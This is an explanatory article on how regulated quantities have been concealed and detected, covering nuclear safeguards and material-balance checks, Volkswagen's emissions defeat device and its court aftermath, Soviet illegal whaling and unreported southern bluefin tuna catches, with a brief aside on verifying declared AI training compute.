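# How firms and states have hidden regulated quantities, and how they were found out

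## What does it mean to hide a regulated quantity?

A regulated quantity is an amount that a law, treaty or market rule limits or requires someone to report. Examples are the tonnes of cod a trawler lands, the grams of nitrogen oxides a car emits per kilometre, the kilograms of plutonium in a store, the costs in a company's accounts and the interest rate at which a bank says it can borrow. The declared figure is the amount the regulated party reports. Carmakers, fishing fleets, banks and governments have at times declared figures they knew to be false.

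Concealment is deliberate action to keep the true amount, or the activity behind it, from those entitled to know it. A faulty scale or a careless clerk can also produce a wrong declared figure, but an unintended error is not concealment. Outsiders who see only the wrong figure often cannot tell whether the error was deliberate, and they sometimes guess wrong. A false alarm is a mistaken suspicion of concealment.

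### Why regulators start from declared figures

The regulated party is already present where the quantity can be measured. A nuclear plant weighs its own drums, and a trawler's crew sees every net come up. To collect the same numbers itself, a ministry would need scales and staff at every site, all year. So regulators usually leave the measuring to the operator and concentrate on testing the results.

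The most fully documented system of this kind is nuclear safeguards, the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states do not turn civilian uranium and plutonium into weapons. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), the plant operator measures the material and keeps the records, the state reports to the agency, and inspectors verify the records independently.

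A declared figure is useful even when it is false. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that reporting rules force a deceptive state to tell a much more detailed lie, which is easier to disprove. If Russia reported only its total number of long-range missiles, a rival would need to know about many bases to show that the total was wrong, but because Russia reports the number at each base, inspecting a single base can expose a false count.

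A detailed explanation is also more likely to contradict other evidence. Syria said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. Syria's atomic energy agency stopped the deliveries after a building at Dair Alzour was destroyed. The IAEA concluded that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor there.

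### Correct and complete

Anyone checking a declaration needs to know whether it is correct and complete. It is correct if the amounts on the form match the amounts at the places it lists, and complete if it lists every place and amount it should. To check correctness, an inspector can start with the buildings and weights named in the declaration. The declaration provides no such starting point for checking completeness, because it doesn't show where any omitted buildings are.

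For decades the IAEA mainly checked whether states' reports were correct. Richard Hooper, who managed the reform that changed this, recalled in an IAEA (2003) article that inspectors used to verify a state's first report location by location and tacitly assume that it was complete. The discovery of Iraq's clandestine weapons programme in the early 1990s ended that assumption.

The agency now tests completeness indirectly, by comparing the declaration with everything else it can learn. It checks whether the state's production, imports and stocks of nuclear material fit the amount its declared programme would use, whether its purchases of specialised equipment fit its declared plants, and whether dust samples from a declared building contain only what the state says it handles there. When something doesn't fit, the agency asks the state to explain, so the method depends heavily on cooperation.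 In Hooper's account, South Africa cooperated through a long and difficult review that eventually succeeded. North Korea cooperated at first, then less and less as problems surfaced, and in 2003 the agency still could not say whether North Korea's first report had been complete.

The computing power used to train AI models, which developers largely report themselves, raises both the question of whether a declared figure is accurate and the question of whether anything was left undeclared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how an operator might declare a training run of 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ways to look for computing clusters that nobody declared.

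### Four ways to conceal

One way to hide a regulated quantity is to comply only during the test. A driver who knows where the speed camera stands brakes before it and accelerates afterwards. The camera's reading is accurate, but it is no guide to the driver's speed on the rest of the journey. The IAEA's glossary lists a nuclear version, in which a state borrows material from another plant to cover a shortage during an inspection.

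Stating a false number takes less choreography. A shopkeeper takes £1,000 in cash on a Saturday and enters £700 in the books.

Relabelling means recording the full amount in a category the rule does not count. Suppose a city caps the rent on a flat at £900 and the landlord wants £1,100. The lease lists £900 as rent and £200 as a furniture charge, for a table and two chairs. An auditor who adds up the payments will find every pound, so someone has to check what the £200 was for to expose the landlord.

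The last way is to carry out the regulated activity at an undeclared site, one that nobody has reported to the regulator. For example, a distiller might pay duty on every bottle from a licensed still but run a second still in a barn. Inspectors could visit the licensed still every week and find nothing wrong. In a middle case, which the IAEA calls misuse, the undeclared activity happens at a declared site, as when the operator of an inspected reactor puts in undeclared uranium, leaves it until some has turned into plutonium, and then removes it.

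Real schemes mix these. The distiller with the barn also has to account for the extra grain, and will probably report false numbers for it.

### How concealment comes to light

A detection channel is the route by which evidence of concealment first reaches outsiders. Outsiders could learn of the still in the barn through any of eight channels.

| Detection channel | What it is | How it might expose the barn still |
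|---|---|---|
| Insider | An employee, contractor or defector who knows of the concealment from within | A sacked farmhand writes to the excise office |
| Physical trace | A material effect that the hidden activity leaves behind, such as exhaust gas, isotopes or heat | The stream below the barn runs warm |
| Statistical anomaly | A pattern in reported figures that honest reporting would rarely produce | The distiller declares exactly the same output for 36 months |
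| Balance check | A comparison of what went in, what came out and what remains, to see whether an amount is missing | The grain that went in would make far more spirit than came out |
| Third-party record | A record of the same activity kept by someone else, such as a buyer, bank, supplier or utility | The grain merchant's invoices show the extra deliveries |
| Outside investigator | A journalist, researcher, campaigner or investor with no official role who goes looking | A local reporter counts the lorries |
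| Accident | An unplanned event that exposes the activity | The barn burns down |
| State intelligence | What a government learns through spies, satellites and intercepted messages | Customs officers across the border tap a buyer's phone |

Tax data are unusually good for measuring how misreporting varies with third-party reporting. According to the US Internal Revenue Service's *Federal Tax Compliance Research* (2023), Americans misreported 1% of income when someone else both reported the payment and withheld tax, as employers do with wages. They misreported 6% when others reported the payment but withheld nothing, and 55% when there was little or no outside reporting, as with the earnings of sole traders.

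Those figures cover 2014 to 2016, and they do not isolate the effect of the record, since sole traders also differ from employees in other ways and often deal in cash. Still, the differences are large. A taxpayer who knows the employer has already reported their wages has little to gain by reporting a different amount, so the record can deter false reporting as well as expose it.

State intelligence is most useful against undeclared sites, where inspectors have no list to check. Its weakness is credibility. Baker notes that national agencies share information voluntarily and inconsistently, that satellite images can be ambiguous, and that a document from a spy agency might be fake. Material volunteered by states and organisations makes up only a very small part of the IAEA's information, according to its *Information collection and evaluation*.

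A tip therefore usually needs stronger evidence to support it. Where the treaty allows, inspectors visit the suspect building and wipe its surfaces with a cloth. A laboratory can then measure the isotopes in single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across to identify what kind of nuclear material people have handled there.

### A balance check with small numbers

A balance check looks like the most objective of the eight channels, because it is only arithmetic. Nuclear accountants call the result "material unaccounted for". The equation, as the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives it, amounts to this:

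gap = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of a regulated powder, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. The book balance is therefore 110 kg. Staff weigh what is in the store and find 107 kg, a gap of 3 kg.

Has somebody taken 3 kg? Each of the four amounts comes from a measurement, and every measurement has some error. Suppose the typical error (the standard deviation) is 1 kg for each amount, and that the four errors are independent. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

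√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 kg

A range of two standard deviations either side of the result conventionally gives about 95% confidence. Here that range is 3 ± 4 kg, or −1 kg to 7 kg. It includes zero, so perhaps nothing is missing, but it also includes 6 kg, so the check cannot rule out that 6 kg is missing.

If better scales reduce the error on each amount to 0.25 kg, the combined error falls to 0.5 kg and the range narrows to between 2 kg and 4 kg. Measurement error is then a poor explanation for the gap. The gap still doesn't prove concealment, because powder sticks in pipes, pipes leak, and clerks mistype weights. The gap should be exactly zero only where staff count whole items, such as sealed fuel assemblies.

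Measurement error can hide more plutonium at a larger plant. For plants that separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel, the IAEA expects a standard deviation of about 1% in the material balance. It also treats about 8 kg of plutonium as the amount at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. At a plant that handles 800 kg a year, a 1% error is 8 kg. If inspectors raise the alarm only when the apparent loss passes two standard deviations, or 16 kg, someone who takes 8 kg in a year will set it off about one time in six. The IAEA's glossary lists this as a concealment method in its own right, in which the diverter falsifies nothing and relies on measurement error to cover the loss. A more careful diverter can also overstate the waste to bring the apparent loss closer to zero.

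Gaps of this size occur. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2016/17* records an apparent loss of 38.172 kg of plutonium at Sellafield, the reprocessing site in north-west England, and gives measurement uncertainty as the major source of such differences. Two years earlier, the regulator had recorded an apparent loss of only 1.735 kg there and an apparent gain of 0.954 kg at neighbouring Windscale. Theft cannot explain a gain, so gains are a reminder that much of the variation in these figures is noise.

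In 2005 newspapers reported that Sellafield could not account for about 30 kg of plutonium. *Plutonium books don't balance at UK plant* (Ball, 2005) estimated that this was enough for seven bombs, but added that the material might never have existed. The UK Atomic Energy Authority replied, in a statement carried in Dawn's *About 30kg of plutonium unaccounted for in UK*, that the gap was within international standards for measurement at such plants and that it had no reason to believe any plutonium had really been lost. No evidence of theft emerged, and the episode looks like a false alarm. But if a 30 kg gap is ordinary at such a plant, it would have looked just as ordinary had someone taken the plutonium. The IAEA therefore backs up its accounts with seals and cameras.

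### When did anyone find out?

Detection seldom happens all at once, so it helps to distinguish three dates. The first outside signal is the date when evidence first reaches someone outside the scheme, whether or not that person acts on it. Public proof is the date when evidence that a sceptic could check is first publicly available. Official admission is the date when the firm or state responsible admits the concealment. The detection lag is the time from the start of concealment to public proof.

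Say the distiller sets up the barn still in 2010. The farmhand writes to the excise office about it in 2012, but the office doesn't act on the letter. In 2016 the barn burns down and the local paper prints photographs of the still. The distiller pleads guilty in 2019. The detection lag is six years, from 2010 to 2016, and the channel is the insider, even though the fire supplied the proof. The excise office had the farmhand's evidence for four of those six years, so the distiller's cunning explains only part of the delay. Admission can come much later than proof, or never. The starting date is often uncertain too, because it may rest on the word of the people who did the hiding.

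All of this applies only to schemes that were discovered. Those that are still hidden, or that ended without anyone noticing, leave no case to study. They may well have been the better made ones, and it is hard to say how far their absence skews the record. Tax officials can correct for this in part. The IRS assumes that its auditors miss some unreported income and adds a statistical estimate of the amount, which it can make because it audits large numbers of broadly similar returns. Secret weapons programmes are too few and too unlike one another for the same method. Baker reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems in wide use have had no known major failures, but this does not rule out failures that went undetected.

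## How did Volkswagen pass the official tests, and how was it caught?

Volkswagen is one of the best-documented cases of a firm complying only during the test. Between 2009 and 2015, the company and its subsidiaries sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that kept emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx) low in the laboratory but let them rise on the road. These gases irritate the lungs and help to form smog. The sales figure comes from the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, in which Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and accepted a detailed statement of facts.

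Before selling a new model, a carmaker needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The application includes test results and a description of every device that alters the emissions controls. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues a separate approval. A carmaker can therefore submit accurate test results and still deceive both regulators by leaving a device out of its application.

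### What happens in the laboratory

In an official test, a technician puts the car's driving wheels on rollers and follows a speed profile that sets the car's speed for each second. The main American city test lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 17.77 km and averages about 34 km/h, with frequent stops. As Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* (2017), the profile is public so that independent testers can repeat the test fairly. But a carmaker can also use the profile to write software that recognises the test.

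Carmakers have a reason to cheat on diesel NOx tests because the methods for reducing NOx have drawbacks. Feeding some exhaust gas back into the engine lowers NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles, when the rules required 120,000. Volkswagen's larger engines removed NOx by injecting a urea solution into the exhaust, but using enough of it would have required a bigger tank, which would have reduced boot space.

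The idea was also old. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that burned a richer, dirtier fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, and regulators then tested cars with it off. Volkswagen itself paid $120,000 in 1974 to settle an American case over defeat devices, the legal term for equipment that undermines emissions controls outside the test.

### The "acoustic function"

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were designing a 2.0-litre diesel for the American market, where stricter NOx limits would apply from 2007. Their supervisors concluded that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy. The engineers borrowed the concept for their solution from the "acoustic function" in the software of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. On 17 May 2006 one engineer warned colleagues by email that this function was pure "cycle-beating", meaning that it gamed the test,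 and that they could not use it in America in that form.

Other engineers objected that autumn. At a meeting in November, a supervisor told them to carry on and, in effect, not to get caught. On 10 November, an engineer at IAV, a Berlin company half owned by Volkswagen, documented the change that would turn the acoustic function into the defeat device, according to IAV's *Plea Agreement* with the US Department of Justice. The software's technical documents fit that date, since Contag and colleagues found no speed-profile checks in the versions from late 2006 and five in a version from May 2007.

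When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. It allowed test mode at temperatures from −50 °C to 140 °C, so almost any journey began in that mode. The software then tracked how far the car had travelled over time and compared this with stored upper and lower limits for each official test. Once the car had gone outside the limits for every test, the software switched to road mode.

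A car driving at 110 km/h on a motorway covers about 18 km in ten minutes, while a car on the city test takes 31 minutes to go that far. The software could therefore rule out the city test long before ten minutes had passed. In road mode, it weakened the emissions controls, and NOx emissions sometimes reached 35 times the American limit.

Volkswagen's cars started in test mode, which made them less likely to fail a laboratory test by running in road mode. A car that stayed in test mode on the road would run cleaner than intended, but its parts could not withstand long periods in that mode. In 2012 exhaust hardware began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the software was not switching to road mode when it should. They explained this to two supervisors, who each told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate the problem.

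The engineers then reversed the default, so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode when the software detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they added a check on the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers. In the version that Contag and colleagues reconstructed, turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second ruled out some of the stored tests. Volkswagen installed the software in new cars, and in older ones during maintenance.

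### The study that found the gap

Road measurements in Europe had shown high NOx emissions from diesel cars. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental research organisation, wanted to use diesels that met the stricter American limits to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. It was not looking for fraud when it hired a team at West Virginia University. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recall in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* that they proposed a budget of about $193,662, with several options, and received about $69,387.

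They had planned to test near their own campus and in Florida, but moved the tests to southern California, where they could find suitable cars and use CARB's laboratory. Between March and May 2013 they drove three cars with portable instruments over five routes that covered cities, motorways and hills, and took one car on a further trip of nearly 4,000 km. They also ran the two Volkswagens on CARB's rollers. The road results below come from the ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* The limit was about 0.044 g/km.

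| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the hilly route |

The Jetta therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as it had on the rollers. Faulty instruments were unlikely to explain the difference, because the team had compared the portable equipment with the laboratory's own by running both on the Passat. The BMW's results suggested that a diesel could stay within the limit in most kinds of driving.

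### From the report to the admission

The team presented its data at a workshop in March 2014 and delivered its final report in May. CARB and the EPA began asking Volkswagen why the cars polluted so much more on the road than in the official tests. The agencies asked more specific questions over time, and CARB ran more tests of its own.

A Volkswagen task force had already briefed a supervisor in April on the fines the company could face if regulators found the device. Supervisors decided to hide it while appearing to cooperate. In October 2014 employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical issues explained the gap, and in December the company announced a voluntary recall. A software update from around that time, which Volkswagen described to regulators and customers as an improvement, made the cheating more precise by including the steering-wheel check. Volkswagen and CARB were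 still discussing the excess emissions in August 2015.

In January 2015 CARB refused to approve the 2016 models with Audi's 3.0-litre engine until Audi confirmed that they didn't share the problem. Audi employees falsely gave that assurance on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

Regulators threatened to withhold approval for Volkswagen's 2016 models, which it could not sell without certificates. According to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Pleads Guilty*, Oliver Schmidt, the former manager of the company's American environmental office, admitted that management told him that summer to win CARB's approval without disclosing the device. On 18 August, supervisors approved a script for a meeting with CARB in El Monte, California. At the meeting the next day, an employee departed from the script and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently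 on rollers than on the road.

Volkswagen formally admitted using the defeat device to the regulators on 3 September, and the EPA made the violation public on 18 September. In the meantime, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, after several of them took an in-house lawyer's remarks as a hint to do so. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files.

### What measurement proved, and what it could not

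The West Virginia study showed that two cars that passed in the laboratory polluted far more on the road, but it did not show why. Hills, cold weather, hard acceleration or a faulty part can all raise emissions, and Volkswagen offered explanations of this sort for more than a year. Exhaust readings could not show that somebody had written software to recognise the test. Proving that required access to the code or information from someone who knew the design.

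The employee at El Monte gave that missing piece to regulators who were already asking the right question and withholding a certificate. Engineers had objected to their supervisors in 2006 and again over the steering-wheel check, but the agreed facts give no sign that any of them went to a regulator. The first outside signal was therefore a physical trace, which researchers with no official role measured in spring 2013. Public proof came in September 2015, a little over nine years after the "cycle-beating" email.

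Regulators might eventually have proved their case without Volkswagen's admission. On 2 November 2015 the EPA accused the company of fitting a defeat device to the 3.0-litre cars too. Volkswagen denied it the same day, but Audi admitted it on 19 November. The EPA had an advantage in this second case, though, because it already knew what sort of software to suspect.

The plea establishes less about who knew. The BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal* (2017) reports that the FBI, citing cooperating witnesses, alleged that in July 2015 executive management authorised continued concealment. The statement Volkswagen agreed to mentions no such decision.

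### Reading the code

Emissions tests had missed the device for years. Contag and colleagues later found it repeatedly by examining firmware, the software stored in an engine's control computer. They collected 963 copies of firmware from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify their engines. They wrote a program, CurveDiff, to search these copies for the device's distinctive step, in which the software looks up two limits for the same moment and checks whether the distance travelled lies between them. CurveDiff compared any such limits with the published tests.

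It analysed 924 images successfully (the paper's introduction gives 926) and found a potential defeat device in 406. At least one test profile was active in 333 of those. In 247 images, the team could confirm automatically that the device changed the settings for recirculating exhaust gas. The team used whatever images it could find, so the 406 can't be used to estimate the share of all Volkswagen cars affected.

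Code inspection succeeded because the firmware has to contain the settings for both modes and the profiles of the tests it recognises, and inspectors can read these at any time without a car. A standard emissions test creates the conditions under which the software complies, so repeating the test would only produce more clean results. CurveDiff took less than two minutes per firmware image on average, which the team estimated was at least a hundred times faster than a test on rollers.

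However, the team began after Volkswagen had confessed and earlier researchers had taken one of its devices apart, and it had engineering documents that had leaked to enthusiasts. CurveDiff also recognises only devices that check distance against time, so the team had to read the Fiat 500X's documents and firmware manually to find its different design. After 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as a standard test, the Fiat's software cleaned out its NOx trap less often. Fiat Chrysler had publicly denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test. Bosch supplied the control computers for both companies, and the researchers found strong evidence that Bosch had created both devices and that the carmakers had enabled them.

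Outsiders without access to the code can vary the test instead. The ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) presents a seven-step method for doing this and applies it to two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars. Their emissions controls weakened at around 12 °C, and also in response to engine temperature and some measure of how long the car had been running. When several of these conditions were combined, NOx reached 20 times the limit. The ICCT called the causes suspected defeat devices because its measurements could not reveal their purpose. Carder and colleagues suggested that regulators use surprise speed profiles or change the official ones periodically. Software cannot match a profile that its programmers have never seen, though it might still detect other signs of a laboratory, such as a steady temperature.

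### What the courts have decided

On 26 May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. Euronews' *German court convicts four ex-Volkswagen managers of fraud in emissions scandal* (2025) reports prison terms of four and a half years for the former head of diesel development and two years and seven months for the former head of drivetrain electronics. The other two received suspended sentences, and all four could appeal. The former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, was due to stand trial with them, but the court separated his case in 2021 after his lawyers said he was too ill to attend. By the time of the verdict the scandal had cost Volkswagen more than €33 billion in fines and compensation.

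A much larger dispute in England is about whether other carmakers did the same thing. About 1.6 million claimants have sued various manufacturers, and the High Court examined 20 sample vehicles made by Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën. On 10 July 2026, Lady Justice Cockerill rejected most of the allegations.

Both sides accepted that the cars did not have to meet the test's limits outside the test, so high emissions on the road broke no rule by themselves. The claimants had to prove that the cars had a prohibited defeat device, and showing that the emissions controls worked less well on the road was not enough. According to the High Court's summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), such a device senses some feature of the test and has the purpose of making the controls work better when it senses that feature.

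Suppose two cars each emit ten times the test limit on a cold morning. The first car's software weakens the emission controls whenever the air is below 10 °C. The second car's software weakens them once the car departs from the test's speed profile. A road measurement would give the same result for both. Under the judge's definition, the second car has a defeat device, but the first has one only if the purpose of its cold-weather setting was to favour the test. American law is broader and covers devices that weaken the controls in normal driving, whether or not they recognise a test, with exceptions such as protecting the engine.

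The judge did find against two manufacturers, over a coolant-temperature device that Mercedes removed in a December 2015 update and a fuel-injection strategy in some older Peugeot and Citroën cars. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants, counts three of the 20 vehicles as having "VW-style" test recognition. But the judge was not persuaded that the Mercedes device made the emissions controls any less effective. She added that a broader definition would have covered devices in cars from every lead manufacturer, although most of the allegations would still have failed.

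The claimants' lawyers said the ruling "adopted a significantly narrower interpretation of the law" than courts elsewhere in Europe apply, as Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports. The manufacturers say their cars are fundamentally different from Volkswagen's and that emissions controls may legitimately work differently in different conditions. About 800,000 similar claims against other carmakers depend on the ruling.

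The claimants asked to postpone a damages trial listed for 26 October 2026 while they sought to appeal. Every lead manufacturer except Mercedes and Renault supported the request, according to the High Court's *Various Claimants v Mercedes Benz Cars UK Limited and others* (2026). Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports that Mercedes has told a London court it owes its customers nothing because they suffered no loss. The judge refused permission to appeal on 8 October, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). The claimants would therefore have to apply directly to the Court of Appeal, which their lawyers say they intend to do.

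## How were hidden catches of fish and whales found out?

Investigators cannot repeat a fishing trip to check the reported catch, as regulators could retest a suspect Volkswagen. By the time anyone doubts a boat's figures, its catch may be in a freezer on another continent. Two of the best-documented cases are Soviet whaling, where the proof came from notes that biologists had kept, and southern bluefin tuna, where it came from the sales records of fish markets.

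### How a catch quota works

A catch quota caps the amount of a species that fishers may take in a season. Countries that share a stock agree on a total, with scientific advice on how much fishing the stock can withstand, and divide it among themselves. Each government can then split its share among its boats. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) manages quotas in this way for a large, valuable fish that is eaten mainly as sashimi in Japan. The total for the 2024 season was 20,647 tonnes, of which 6 tonnes covered fish that die in research and members shared the rest (CCSBT, 2025).

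Often only the crew sees the whole catch. Tuna longliners, which set lines carrying about 3,000 hooks, make long voyages and freeze what they catch. The captain records the catch in a logbook. An official who meets the boat in port sees the fish frozen and gutted, when southern bluefin is hard to tell from bigeye, another tuna. An observer on board can watch the fish come in, but has to live for months among people who may earn more if the observer overlooks part of the catch.

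False figures also distort later quotas, because scientists use reported catches to estimate how many animals are left.

### The Soviet whaling fleets

In 1946 the Soviet Union and 14 other nations signed the convention that created the International Whaling Commission (IWC). The IWC limited catches, closed some areas and seasons, and banned killing certain species, calves, nursing mothers, and whales below a minimum length. Members had to report the species, sex, length and location of each whale they caught.

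From 1948 Soviet fleets largely ignored these rules. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that Soviet whalers killed 534,119 whales in all and left 178,726 of them unreported. Their figures for the Antarctic fleets from 1946 to 1986 include these:

| Species | Declared | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Blue, including pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
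| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species | 185,768 | 338,336 |

The Soviet Union declared one humpback for every 18 it killed, and one southern right whale for every 842. It also declared about 8,000 fin whales that it had never caught. Whalers could usually catch fin whales legally, so the invented ones helped to account for oil and meat from protected species. The overall total was therefore much less wrong than the figures for the species that most needed protection. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* reports that the declared figures for that ocean were false for 8 of the 12 species hunted.

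*Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) traces the illegal killing of whales to the state's production plan. Crews who met their target earned a 25% bonus, and those who beat it by 20% earned 60%. Planners sometimes set the next year's target at what the fleet had just achieved, so crews had to kill more whales to earn the same bonus. In August 1967, the fleet of the factory ship *Dalniy Vostok* missed its monthly target. In September it went to the Sea of Okhotsk and killed 126 right whales, which the convention protected. The fleet's inspectors wrote that it could not have met its yearly target while strictly following the rules.

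Those inspectors worked for the same ministry as the whalers. Their report described their main task as helping to fulfil the plan as well as reducing violations. Clapham and Ivashchenko recount in *A Whale of a Deception* that Alexei Solyanik, who commanded the fleets that killed the most humpbacks, had his son appointed as a whaling inspector.

### Two sets of records

The ministry and its scientists needed the true figures, so crews and biologists recorded each whale accurately. The inspector and an official called the Engineer of Whaling then altered the records every day or every week. They deleted calves, nursing mothers and some protected whales, relabelled other protected whales as legal species, and left in a few violations to make the data look realistic.

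In 1964 a young biologist called Yuri Mikhalev saw the first whale he examined recorded as the wrong species. It was a Bryde's whale, which has three ridges on its head, but the senior biologist logged it as a sei whale on the orders of the ship's KGB officer. The fleet had no permission to hunt outside the Antarctic, and Bryde's whales live only in warm water, so an honest entry would have revealed where the ship had been.

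Changing a whale's length was more awkward. Somebody could add half a metre or a metre on paper to a whale that was slightly too short, but the ministry calculated production weights from length, so a longer whale implied more oil and meat than the crew had obtained. To compensate, crews sometimes recorded large whales as shorter than they were. The altered data had too many whales just above the legal minimum and too few in the next size group, while other measurements of the same animals were still correct. Mikhalev later used discrepancies like these to show that the falsification had continued after 1972.

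The IWC put foreign observers on the factory ships in 1972. Norway had proposed the scheme in 1955, but the Soviet Union had resisted it for years. The observers on Soviet ships came from the Japanese whaling industry, and Japan was buying Soviet whale meat, so some of them had a reason to overlook violations. Officers sometimes invited an observer to a cabin for food and a lot of vodka when illegal whales were on their way to the ship. Crews also killed three small minke whales and reported them as two larger ones. However, the large-scale illegal hunting did stop that year, so the scheme may have helped even though individual observers were easy to evade.

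### Two misplaced tags

Other countries had evidence much earlier. British scientists had started tagging living whales by firing numbered steel cylinders into them. Whalers who found a cylinder in a carcass reported its number, so biologists could work out how far the whale had travelled. In 1962 the Soviet Union reported finding tag 15898 in a sperm whale and tag 21815 in a fin whale. The tagging records showed that both tags had gone into humpbacks.

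Some people assumed these were clerical errors, but Graeme Chittleborough, an Australian biologist who specialised in humpbacks, disagreed. In a 1965 paper he estimated how fast two humpback populations were dying and compared this with the known catches.

Suppose the evidence implies that 20% of a population dies each year. If natural causes kill 8% of the population and declared catches account for another 4%, the deaths of the remaining 8% are unexplained. This is a balance check on living animals, and it depends heavily on a good estimate of natural deaths. Chittleborough found that the known catches were far too small, considered other explanations, and concluded that somebody was killing large numbers of humpbacks illegally. He did not name the Soviet Union, but he cited the two tags.

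The IWC did not pursue the matter. Ivashchenko and Clapham conclude that many people there knew the Soviet Union was breaking the rules, though probably not on what scale. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed large numbers of female sperm whales and reported them as males. These false reports led the IWC to conclude that whalers were killing too many males, so it lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to take the smaller females, which Soviet whalers had already depleted.

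### The biologists who kept the real figures

Mikhalev and some of his colleagues complained to the authorities, who stopped his pay for eight months. He kept writing, and the fisheries minister eventually summoned the group to Moscow. The minister offered to end the whaling the next day if they could tell him what would replace its products in the Five-Year Plan. A later commission received Mikhalev's evidence but blamed nobody.

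Another biologist, Dmitry Tormosov, worked mainly on the *Yuriy Dolgorukiy* fleet, where staff filled in a "whale passport" for each animal. The rules required them to destroy the passports, usually by burning, after writing the season's reports. Tormosov thought this was an unacceptable waste of data and secretly kept more than 57,000 of them, covering 15 years.

The hidden whale catches came to light partly by chance. In 1992 Peter Best, a South African biologist, complained to his colleague Robert Brownell that he had too few right whale foetuses to publish a study of pregnancy. Brownell mentioned this to Alexey Yablokov, a Russian whale biologist, who offered data on several hundred. The species had been protected since 1935, so nobody should have had data on that many.

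In late 1993 Yablokov, by then an adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, told a conference in Texas about the illegal whaling. Tormosov, Mikhalev and two other former Soviet biologists, Fred Berzin and Vyacheslav Zemsky, helped recover the original records. Researchers have since corrected almost all the catch figures for the Southern Hemisphere.

Detection took about 45 years, from 1948 to 1993. The best-documented early sign was the pair of tags in 1962, which conflicted with a third-party record, but insiders supplied the proof. They had known the truth throughout, but the Soviet Union had classified their data as secret, and they came forward only after it collapsed.

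### Counting tuna at the market

Investigators could uncover the hidden catch of southern bluefin tuna without an insider because nearly all the fish went to Japan. Many of them pass through wholesale auctions there that publish their sales.

Australia, Japan and New Zealand first limited their catches of southern bluefin tuna in 1985. The limits did not restrict Japan's longliners until 1989, when the three countries cut the total by around half. Doubts about the declared catches began soon afterwards. In the late 1990s the commission's scientists received an analysis of Japanese market data, but it was withdrawn because of doubts about the statistics. In 2005 the Australian government commissioned its own analysis, which used evidence from the Australian industry and suggested that Japan's markets had sold far more southern bluefin than the official catches could explain. Australia and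 Japan then agreed to an independent review, which reported in 2006.

Polacheck and Davies (2008), in *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna*, describe why estimating the catch from market sales is difficult. Some fish appear in more than one market's sales figures, and others come from Australian farms or other countries' longliners. Supermarket chains buy some tuna directly, so it never reaches an auction, and frozen tuna can stay in storage for years.

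Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. The auctions record sales of 9,000 tonnes, of which 1,000 are double-counted, 1,000 came from farms and 1,000 came from foreign boats. That leaves 6,000 tonnes from Japanese boats. If 60% of their catch goes through the auctions, they must have caught 10,000 tonnes, but if 80% does, they caught 7,500. If they declared a catch of 6,000 tonnes, 4,000 tonnes are unexplained in the first case and 1,500 in the second.

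The review panel disagreed on some details, so it produced two sets of estimates. To convert sales into annual catches, the commission's scientists assumed that about 70% of a catch reached the market in the first year after it was caught and 30% in the second. Under either set of estimates the gap was very large, at about 178,000 tonnes from 1985 to 2005. From 1994, just after the commission was formed, to 2005, sales exceeded the members' allocations by about 133,000 tonnes, or roughly 11,000 tonnes a year.

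The results for the early years make the method more credible. From 1984 to 1988, when the limits did not yet restrict Japanese boats, the estimated unreported catch was either −3% or 7% of Japan's reported catch. After 1990 it was more than 100%. If double counting or a similar error had caused the whole gap, there should have been a large gap in the 1980s too, unless the markets happened to change just as the limits began to restrict the boats.

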